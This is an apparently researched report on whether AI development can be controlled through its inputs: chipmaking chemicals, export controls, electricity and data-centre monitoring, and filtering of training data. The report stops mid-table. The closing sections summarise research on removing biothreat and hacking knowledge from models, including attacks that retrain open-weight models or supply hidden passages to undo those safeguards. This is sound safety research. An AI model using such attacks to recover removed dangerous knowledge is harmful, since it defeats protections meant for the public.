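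## Chemicals and materials used up in chipmaking

TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025) points out that the makers of high-bandwidth memory depend on materials sold by a few Japanese firms. Much of the rest of the chip industry depends on them too. These materials are the closest thing in the AI supply chain to a drug precursor, because factories use them up with every wafer, the silicon disc on which they make chips, and have to keep buying more. Strictly speaking, most are essential chemicals, like the permanganate used in cocaine production, because they don't stay in the finished chip.

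### What a factory consumes

*The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) describes photoresist as a light-sensitive coating. The factory spreads it on the wafer and shines light on it through a patterned mask. A developing chemical then removes parts of the coating to leave the circuit pattern. The most advanced chips need photoresists that work with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

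Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to strip layers off wafers and clean them. It is also used to make several specialty etching gases. China is the largest producer of crude hydrogen fluoride, but traces of other elements can ruin a chip, so Japanese firms buy the crude form from China and purify it. Japanese media put these firms' share of the world's etching-grade supply at 70%.

These materials cost little compared with the chips they help to make. In the year to August 2019, South Korea imported about $33.6 million a month of the relevant chemicals from Japan, equal to about 0.4% of the $8.4 billion a month of chips and display parts it exported. Even if the chemicals made up 1% of a factory's costs, a sevenfold rise in their price would raise its total costs by only 6%.

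Most of the neon used in lithography came from a few firms in Ukraine, and its price rose by 600% after the country's conflict with Russia began in 2014. Chipmakers paid the higher price and recycled as much of the gas as they could. A tax on such materials would hardly slow a chipmaker, but a refusal to sell could stop its production lines.

### Japan's licences for South Korea

Japan came close to such a refusal in July 2019. It announced that Japanese firms would need a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic used largely in displays. Until then, one bulk licence could cover many shipments. Japan cited national security, but news reports linked the decision to a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies during the Second World War.

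The rule covered only some photoresists and polyimides. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) notes that the only photoresist covered was the kind for EUV machines, which made up less than 1% by quantity of its customs category. Officials examined hydrogen fluoride most strictly because it is also on control lists for chemical weapons.

Although Japan approved some shipments in August 2019 and, according to Kim (2024) in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, never enforced an outright ban, trade still changed. Kim's figures from Korean customs compare imports from Japan with their monthly average in the 18 months before the announcement, set here at 100.

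| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports before the controls | Imports from Japan in July 2019 | Monthly average, July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% (leaving out imports from Belgium) | 192 | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 109 | 83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 17 | 12 |

Kim explains the pattern by how much each material's buyers depended on Japan. Korean firms switched to other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, but they had almost nowhere else to buy photoresist, so they stocked up while they could. Photoresist imports nearly doubled in the month of the announcement, fell sharply two months later while firms used their stocks, and were back to normal after a year.

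Makioka and Zhang used a stricter test, comparing Japan's sales of each material to South Korea with its sales to other countries and its sales of similar products to control for wider changes in demand. They estimate that the controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. They found no clear effect on photoresist or polyimide, as one would expect if the rule covered only a small part of each category.

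### Belgian resist and Korean acid

Korean chipmakers got around the photoresist control partly by buying through Belgium. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, which suggests a shift to expensive EUV resist. But the Belgian supplier was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company. Kim also found that Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, so some of the resist may have come from Japan through Belgium.

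Samsung bought six to ten months' worth of resist from the Belgian firm, according to Kim. Goodman and colleagues put the shelf life of resist at three to six months, so Samsung probably took delivery in stages. A short shelf life helps a regulator because it limits how much a buyer can stockpile before a control takes effect.

As Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, imports from Taiwan and the United States rose at first, but Korean producers soon supplied much of the market. By January 2020, six months after Japan's announcement, the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce the chemical at "12N" purity (99.9999999999%), according to Asia Economy's *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*.

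A firm that could match the Japanese so quickly probably already knew most of what it needed. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that Korean firms capable of making the controlled materials did not increase their research spending after 2019, but invested in plant and other physical assets. The controls gave chipmakers a strong reason to spend months testing a new supplier's acid, which they had little reason to do before because the Japanese product worked. The Korean government also promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to support local production of strategic materials and equipment.

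South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan were still 91% lower by volume in 2022 than in 2018, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell much less, from 88.3% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2022. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) puts it at 65.4% in 2024. Three Japanese firms still hold 97% of the market for EUV resist, and Japan still dominates the gaseous form of hydrogen fluoride that advanced chips need.

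### Did chip production fall?

There is no good evidence that the controls reduced South Korea's chip output. Makioka and Zhang found that chip exports fell relative to other exports in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and they call the result inconclusive. A Korean trade association concluded in July 2020 that new suppliers and local production had "prevented domestic industries from suffering setbacks in securing materials" (The Korea Times, 2020).

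Jeong In-gyo, a trade economist at Inha University, estimated that because of the controls, South Korean buyers had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials they could have had for 100. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korean exports of chipmaking machines to China jumped just as the controls began. They suggest that Samsung and SK hynix were also shifting work to their Chinese factories to secure their supplies.

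None of this shows what a real embargo would have done, because Japan kept issuing licences and chipmakers had time to find alternatives while Japanese material was still arriving. If Japan had refused every shipment of EUV resist, including those from Japanese-owned plants abroad, the most advanced production lines might have stopped once their stocks ran out. Goodman and colleagues expected that chipmakers would need months to qualify another supplier's resist, even a nominally identical one.

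Japan's own producers had the most to lose in the long run. Makioka and Zhang found that the combined sales in Japan of four of them fell by 10.3% between 2020 and 2021, while their South Korean subsidiaries grew. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four firms and has no comparison group. But Mizuho Bank, in *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023), also expected that lifting the controls would not bring back hydrogen fluoride sales, because Korean chipmakers had no reason to give up local suppliers whose product was equally pure.

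In December 2019, Japan again allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist shipments. It restored bulk licences for all three materials on 23 March 2023, according to the *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023) from Japan's trade ministry (METI). The leaders of Japan and South Korea had just met, and South Korea agreed to withdraw a complaint it had filed at the World Trade Organization.

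### China's metals

China has since used its position earlier in the supply chain, in raw materials. It announced export controls on gallium and germanium in July 2023. In 2024 it banned, in principle, exports to the United States of both metals, antimony, and very hard materials such as industrial diamonds.

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, came next. China began requiring licences for seven of them in April 2025. In October it added five more and extended its rules to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. Such rules make it harder to avoid a control by buying through a third country, as Samsung did through Belgium.

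China has suspended much of this while it negotiates with the United States.

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

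The dates for the metals come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains. Both suspensions originally ran for a year, and in November China extended each by only two months.

Such short extensions maintain pressure in trade talks, but they limit production poorly over the long term. Metals last far longer in storage than photoresist, so buyers can use each extension to stockpile them, as Huawei did with memory before the American rule took effect.

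Controls on raw materials also affect countries they don't target. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan. Two days later South Korea's trade ministry said it would review whether it could replace imports from Japan that the ban affected, according to The Korea Times (2026). South Korea is itself vulnerable to such controls because, according to Chinascope, it gets 98% of its gallium from China.

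### A control that hits every chip

Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to clean wafers whether the chips are for cars, phones or accelerators. Accelerators are a tiny share of chips made, so a general cut in hydrogen fluoride supply would almost entirely affect chips unrelated to frontier AI. Gallium and germanium are even less suitable targets, because they matter more for radio, power and optical components than for the silicon processors in accelerators.

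To allow photoresist for car chips but refuse it for AI chips, a government would have to audit factories' production. An end-user certificate would not be enough, because the end user is a factory that may make both. TSMC produces chips for Apple as well as Nvidia. Once the photoresist is in the building, only the factory's own records show which wafers it was used on. Controlling the finished accelerators would be simpler.

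A complete cut-off would also take time to have an effect, since a factory with three months of resist could keep running for three months. Even then, as with high-bandwidth memory, AI developers would lose only the accelerators they had not yet bought.

### Purity as a dividing line

A regulator can control one grade of a chemical instead of the whole chemical. In 2019, Japan controlled EUV resist but not the other 99% of resists, so only the most advanced chipmakers had to apply for permission to keep buying.

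Regulating a chemical by its grade is workable if officials can measure the grade and few firms can produce it. A laboratory can measure the impurities in a sample of hydrogen fluoride. Photoresists are formulated for a particular kind of light, and EUV resist costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, against an average of about $150 for the photoresist that South Korea imported from Japan in 2018. If a seller labelled EUV resist as a cheaper kind but charged the EUV price, the invoice would stand out. Officials could also estimate lawful demand fairly easily, because EUV resist is of little use without one of ASML's EUV machines.

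A control based on purity works only as long as purification stays difficult. A buyer who can get crude hydrogen fluoride can refine it, as Japanese firms did with Chinese supplies, and Soulbrain reached the controlled purity for the liquid form within six months. EUV resist has been a much better barrier so far. Still, its grade only separates advanced chips from older ones, and advanced chips include phone processors as well as AI accelerators. Controlling the resist would reduce the number of factories and customers that a regulator had to watch, but it could not identify the AI chips among them.

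### Chipmaking machines

Machines have proved harder to replace than chemicals. In 2021 South Korea relied on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands for 77.5% of its chipmaking equipment, as Kim Pyeonghwa reported in *South Korea's Semiconductor Equipment Import Dependence at 77%*. Six years after Japan's controls, Korean firms were making their own high-purity acid, but SemiMedia still listed ASML as the only source of EUV machines and Japanese and American firms as the main suppliers of deposition and etching tools.

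Machine controls therefore work on a different timescale from chemical controls. Blocking sales of a chemical can threaten production within months, but the threat fades as the buyer finds another supplier or learns to purify its own. Blocking sales of a machine leaves existing lines running, but limits what the buyer can build for as long as nobody else can make the machine. As with accelerators, the regulator has to act before the machine is delivered. After delivery, it can still block spare parts and servicing, which a factory has to keep buying, like chemicals.

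## Electricity

AI developers never buy photoresist, but their chips use electricity every second they run, and data centres can store very little of it. As Ostrovsky notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), batteries run down after a few hours, so a developer that lost its supply would soon have to stop. Huawei, by contrast, kept making chips from stockpiled memory for more than a year. Power companies also already know who their large customers are and meter their use.

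Electricity is the same for every user, whether it trains a frontier model or lights a hospital. It can come from a gas turbine beside the data centre or from a distant power station.

### The energy in a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Each chip performs about 3.96 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the run takes

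10<sup>26</sup> / (3.96 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 70 million compute hours.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts. The run therefore needs

70 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 98 gigawatt-hours.

Over 100 days, that is an average of 41 megawatts for about 29,000 chips. The 1.4 kilowatts per chip is an assumption. As a rough check, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American power research institute EPRI, puts a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts at its peak. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which would raise the total to 105 gigawatt-hours.

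| Load | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Cluster that trained GPT-4 | 22 |
| The example run | 41 |
| Cluster that trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 | About 150 |
| City of San Diego, on average | About 800 |
| Largest AI data centre in November 2026 (computing equipment only) | About 1,037 |
| All US industry, on average | 120,000 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first. The site could power about 25 such runs at once. In June 2025, the largest site at the time had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, enough to finish the run in ten days. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

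A demand for 41 megawatts is also unremarkable outside the AI industry, since many aluminium smelters draw more. The whole run would use about 0.02% of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres worldwide consumed in 2025, according to International Energy Agency data cited by Our World in Data. Electricity therefore fails the condition that the worrying use should need far more of the input than ordinary uses do.

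The power company cannot tell which customers are training frontier models. One site may train a model in the morning and run one for users in the afternoon, so cutting its power would stop both.

A limit set in megawatts would also get looser every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware does about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year. A training run would need about half as much electricity on chips two years newer.

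### Why a higher price would do little

At 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, a typical US industrial price, the electricity for the example run costs about $8.2 million. A tenfold price rise would raise the cost to $82 million. By the estimate given earlier, Anthropic spent roughly 50 times as much on research and development compute in 2025.

A data centre's yearly costs lead to the same conclusion. Epoch AI models a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power the equipment uses, and on average the site runs at 71% of its capacity. Its electricity use is

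1,000,000 kilowatts × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours.

That costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the share for data centres at 10 to 15%. The cost formula from the first section gives these results:

| Electricity's share of cost | Total cost if the price doubles | Price rise needed to double the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Up 7% | To about 15 times the old price |
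| 15% | Up 15% | To about 8 times the old price |

The effect on the developer is smaller still, because the developer also pays for staff and other things. If compute is 70% of a developer's spending and electricity is 7% of the cost of compute, doubling the electricity price raises total spending by about 5%.

A refused grid connection is a much bigger threat. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion. In its cost model, a company needs to recover about 24% of that each year to cover the hardware and the capital tied up in it, so a gigawatt of servers waiting for power would lose its owner about $600 million a month. Cottier and colleagues found that energy was a small part of development costs, but warned that this did not make power easy to obtain.

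### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In June 2021, China's government banned Bitcoin mining, another kind of computing that uses a lot of power. Miners run specialised machines that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and a correct guess earns new coins. The "hashrate" is the number of guesses per second, usually measured in exahashes (10<sup>18</sup> guesses).

Before the ban, China's share of the world's Bitcoin hashrate had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). After the ban, the world's hashrate fell by 38% in June, and China's reported share dropped to zero in July and August (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021).

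| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

Other countries' shares rose partly because China dropped out of the total. But mining in the United States also grew in absolute terms, from 26 exahashes a second in June to 43 in August. The world total had almost recovered by late December and set a record in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

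Cryptocurrency miners were used to moving. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% as miners brought their machines to the province for its cheap hydropower. Kazakhstan was a less reliable destination. After power cuts in late 2021, its government raised taxes on miners and began to close unregistered operations.

Some mining also continued secretly in China. The reported Chinese hashrate jumped from zero to 30 exahashes a second, or 22% of the world total, in September 2021. Miners hid by using off-grid power and spreading their machines over many small sites.

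The speed of that jump casts doubt on the data. The Cambridge researchers relied on four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their efforts and share the rewards, to report where their members appeared to be. In July 2021 these pools covered only about 37% of the world's hashrate, and miners outside them could have been distributed differently. A miner could also appear to be in another country by routing its internet connection through a server there. The figures for January 2022 gave Germany 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either.

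They thought it unlikely that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. Many Chinese miners had probably kept working through the summer behind foreign connections, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. The reported zero was therefore too low. The fall in the world's hashrate is better evidence that the ban worked at first, because it does not depend on where miners claim to be.

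The 2026 figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with machine sales and the software that miners install, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). The same article calls some Chinese operations "semi-tolerated", and tolerance by officials may partly explain why China still has the third-largest share five years after the ban. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some provinces. Enforcement still has some effect, as Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, links a recent decline to action against miners in Xinjiang.

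Losing the power supply has had a more lasting effect in Iran, where the hashrate fell from about 9 exahashes per second to 2 after American and Israeli strikes damaged energy infrastructure in February 2026. It had not recovered by the summer. But the power shortages caused by the strikes affected everyone on the grid.

Frontier training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining because a large pretraining run needs many chips working together, whereas a single mining machine can run in a shed. Small sites running models for users might still survive a ban on AI computing. Developers could also move their chips abroad, as miners did with their machines, unless export rules stopped them.

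### Queues, pauses and reports

American authorities restricted new data centres in 2026 mainly because of worries about the grid, household bills and local damage. Ostrovsky reports that data-centre construction accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. He adds that some observers blame the rise on poor forecasting by the grid operator.

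Texas's grid operator had an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The operator then delayed its review of the projects. Many of the requests were probably speculative, since AI data centres worldwide had only about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

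Utilities are trying to discourage speculative requests for power with large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big customers. These typically require a deposit or a minimum payment, so that reserving power for an unlikely project costs money. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that public opposition, changing state policies and the way utilities earn their profits complicate these efforts. Utilities use the tariffs to screen customers by their ability to pay, which frontier developers usually have.

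New York went further in June, when its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data-centre permits. *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026) described the freeze as potentially the first statewide moratorium in the country. By mid-July the state had a one-year pause, and *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that AI advocates feared other states would follow.

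*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that state leaders elsewhere have hesitated, but that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) found moratoria in many places around the world.

A pause on construction leaves existing sites running and sends new projects elsewhere. It also treats a data centre for online shops much like one for frontier training. A New York bill, on hold during the moratorium, would require large data centres to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 and could also affect existing sites, according to Burns (2026) in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*.

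Reporting rules are less disruptive. Since 2024 the European Union has required most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. The example run needs about 80 times that much power, so any site big enough for it would exceed the threshold. However, the reports concern energy efficiency and do not show whether an operator is training a frontier model.

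A shortage of grid capacity may also become a weaker reason to refuse a connection. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres partly shut down during peak demand, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. Operators would first have to solve serious technical problems, because training needs a steady power supply.

### Gas turbines as a way round

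Developers who cannot get a grid connection can generate their own electricity. According to Rabobank, a US connection takes 36 to 84 months, while a data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build. Companies have proposed more than 130 gigawatts of on-site power for planned American data centres, over 80% of it from gas.

Many of those proposals may come to nothing, but in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders. The grid still supplies most American data centres. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that by 2028 more than half of the data-centre capacity added each year will have its own power supply.

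On-site power costs $100 to $165 a megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. Even paying $165 instead of $90 would raise a developer's total costs by only about 6%, because electricity makes up 7% of them. For the one-gigawatt site, the extra cost would be about $530 million a year, less than the cost of leaving its servers idle for a month.

On-site power can also be installed quickly. Ostrovsky says that xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis in 122 days by installing gas turbines. The site had more than three times the power of the example run. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose.

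A government could still block this route on its own territory by refusing permits for the turbines or the gas supply. Equipment shortages could also slow it, since Rabobank puts the wait for the largest turbines at three to seven years. But fuel cells can arrive in about 90 days, and a regulator trying to close every route would have to monitor many kinds of generator as well as the grid.

### How power use reveals a site

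Electricity is more useful for finding large data centres than for stopping specific developers. A site that generates its own power avoids the utility's meter, but it still needs fuel and gives off heat.

Meter readings are the best evidence of how much power a site uses and when. On H100s, each megawatt-hour supports about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so a site drawing 5 megawatts would need more than two years to complete the example run. An inspector looking for such runs could therefore give small sites low priority, although newer chips would shorten the time and a developer could divide the work among several sites. If a site burns gas, the gas supplier's records can replace meter readings. A foreign government that wanted to hide a site could withhold both kinds of record.

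Power records are a poor guide to what a site does. Philpot reports that listed Bitcoin miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. When a miner replaces its machines with accelerators, the building may keep the same grid connection and draw a similar amount of power.

Caputo argues that regulators can identify companies scaling up pretraining by tracking their compute and energy. This works best when a developer builds a new site for a large run, and less well when it already has a gigawatt site, because a new run there may replace other work.

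Cooling equipment can also give outsiders clues about how much electricity a data centre uses. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre becomes heat, so a 41-megawatt site must remove about 41 megawatts of heat, and the equipment that does this is often visible from above. Epoch AI estimates the power and computing capacity of data centres from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build them.

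These estimates have large errors. Epoch AI calculates that peak power for a whole data centre with Nvidia's GB200 systems is 2.44 times what the accelerators alone use, but some types of cooling equipment are twice as efficient as others. An outsider also has to guess which chips are inside, and chips two years newer would do about twice as much computing with the same power.

Epoch AI also relies on permits and company disclosures, which a developer trying to hide a site would avoid if it could. New images and filings arrive irregularly, so the researchers often cannot date a construction milestone exactly.

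Once officials know where a site is, they can use its power consumption to help check what the operator tells them. A law could require every data centre above a certain size to declare its chips and main customers, much as chemical plants declare their production. An operator that declared 10,000 H100s should need about 14 megawatts. If the site drew 41 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to ask what was using the other 27.

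## Curated training data

An electricity meter shows roughly how much computing a site does, but not what data its models are learning from. A government worried about a specific danger, such as biological weapons, might therefore try to keep the relevant data from developers. Such controls would mostly cover curated data, which someone has selected, cleaned, labelled or written for a purpose.

Training leaves data intact, so a developer that already has a collection never runs out. Anyone else with a copy can use it too.

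Training data is also easy to copy. At about four bytes a token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train a leading model in early 2025 would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Specialised collections can be far smaller. One set of 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, which researchers use to test safeguards, is about 600 megabytes and would fit on the cheapest memory stick. Once such a file leaks, nobody can find and delete every copy.

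### Which data is scarce

| Kind of data | What it contains | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Pages that software has collected from the internet | The total amount people have written |
| Licensed collections | Archives of books, news, images or code that a developer pays to use | The owner's consent |
| Expert-written tasks | Questions and worked answers by specialists | The specialists' time |
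| Practice environments | Simulated jobs, with a way to score each attempt | The work of building and checking them |
| Sensitive scientific data | For example, measurements of dangerous pathogens | The few laboratories able to produce them |

Web text is running short in one sense, but this scarcity is of no use to a regulator because the text is already public and every developer can collect it. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of web text, 20 times what leading models used in early 2025. Developers get the best results when they increase model size and the amount of data in equal proportion, so training on 20 times as much text would call for a model 20 times as large and 20 × 20 = 400 times as much computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, that would be about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

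Owners of licensed collections can refuse to sell, but they usually refuse over money or copyright, and most of these collections have little to do with any specific danger.

Expert-written tasks and practice environments for reinforcement learning are harder to get. Each environment needs a realistic task and a scoring method that the model cannot cheat. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its latest model across hundreds of subject areas at once and built a shared system for checking the environments' quality, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Building and checking environments takes skilled work, but a finished environment is software, so a copy works as well as the original.

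New scientific measurements are the scarcest kind of curated training data. A developer can hire more people to write programming exercises, but it can't get the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

### Arguments for controlling data

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for regulating data. They argue that laws based on a model's size or training computation overlook small models trained on the right data. One of their examples is image segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a picture belong to which object. A model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while one with 3 billion, nearly 18 times as many, scored 73.4.

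That is good evidence about narrow tasks but weaker evidence about frontier models, which developers value because they can do many different things.

On one account of how models learn, a language model first has to be large enough to become fluent, and after that its accuracy on a subject depends more on the content of its data than on further growth. If this is right, a government could keep a general model from learning about one dangerous subject by restricting data on that subject, without regulating the model itself. It could do this before the developer spent anything on training. Some of the law already exists, since governments restrict classified documents, personal information and images of child abuse whether or not anyone uses them to train AI.

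Gupta and colleagues say their argument assumes that powerful models cannot reason without memorising information, and that methods for training a model on far fewer examples are "still over the horizon". They write that their work would need revisiting if either assumption failed.

Gupta and colleagues also describe how models can combine information from separate sources, which makes withholding data harder. A model given basic physics and chemistry textbooks might produce instructions for a toy rocket that appear in neither book. A capable model might likewise work out some of what a regulator had removed. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues did not know how far this ability extended, and better reasoning should extend it.

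Caputo proposes two ways to regulate data. A law could require a developer to report training on more than a set amount of data, or on data of a sensitive kind, and the resulting model would face extra tests. This would work like the computation thresholds in existing laws. Alternatively, a government or private body could hold the sensitive data and give only vetted researchers access, ideally with some way to trace a leak to its source.

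He doesn't expect either proposal to have much effect on AI progress in general. He writes that data is "unlikely to be the main obstacle to continued frontier AI progress", mainly because developers can generate more of it. His proposals are meant for cases where a risky ability turns out to depend on a specialised data source.

### An experiment with hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models stay ignorant of biological threats when material related to them is removed from the training data. The study compared several models trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on the filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

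The filtering had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had generated from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents passed this search. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then select which of the rest to remove. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data. For a later stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. The two-stage filter removed fewer because its classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged.

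O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. A model that always chose the longest answer would get 46% right, when guessing should give 25%, so they left out questions that models could answer without reading the question itself. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

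On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not noticeably suffer.

The more important test was whether someone could restore the removed knowledge, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of those other methods but had no effect on the filtered models. The main exception was an attack that directly altered the models' internal activity. It worked surprisingly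 well on the multiple-choice questions.

The attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 accelerators, or 34 accelerator-hours, while the example frontier run in the electricity section needs about 70 million. No control on chips, rented computing or power would detect an attack this small, so for someone who already has an open-weight model, the right data may be the main thing they lack. O'Brien and colleagues make the same argument, noting that the biology documents and test questions, together with similar material on other dangers, cost over $200,000 to produce, and that truly hazardous data would probably need rarer expertise.

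A $200,000 price might stop an individual, but not a government or a large company. The documents also include published science, so part of the cost was finding and selecting them. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm it could do.

### When the information arrives later

Filtering failed when the model could find the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

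A different safeguard, called circuit breaking, helped here. It trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Models with both protections resisted answering even when given the passage. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

How much this matters depends on where the passage comes from. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds little if anyone can find the passage with a search engine. If the passage has never been public, the attacker has nothing to put in the prompt. Filtering a model's training data therefore protects much better when the same information is also hard to get elsewhere.

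O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model write false versions of the biology documents and mixed these into the training data, much as manufacturers put bitter additives in industrial alcohol. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often improved the models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

The results come from small models. By the usual rule of thumb, each took

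6 × (6.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

to train, about one part in 20,000 of the computation behind Grok 4. A much larger model may be better at reconstructing what it was not taught. It may also learn more from traces that a filter misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that some early language models appeared to know things that were not in their training data, such as basic French. Unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents, so a developer has to choose between leaving some in and throwing good text away. That paper explores filtering individual tokens instead. Either way, the developer needs accurate labels on a huge amount of text, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as a critical difficulty.

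Most frontier developers already do some filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what it removed or how well the removal worked. Outsiders cannot do the filtering for them, because curating data takes substantial computing resources and access to the developer's training process (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A law that required filtering would be more like a product safety standard than a precursor control, and it would not stop a developer that wanted the dangerous ability.

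### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier-scale model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it was about to release with open weights. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the practice environments. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

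The company then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. Each model had up to three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
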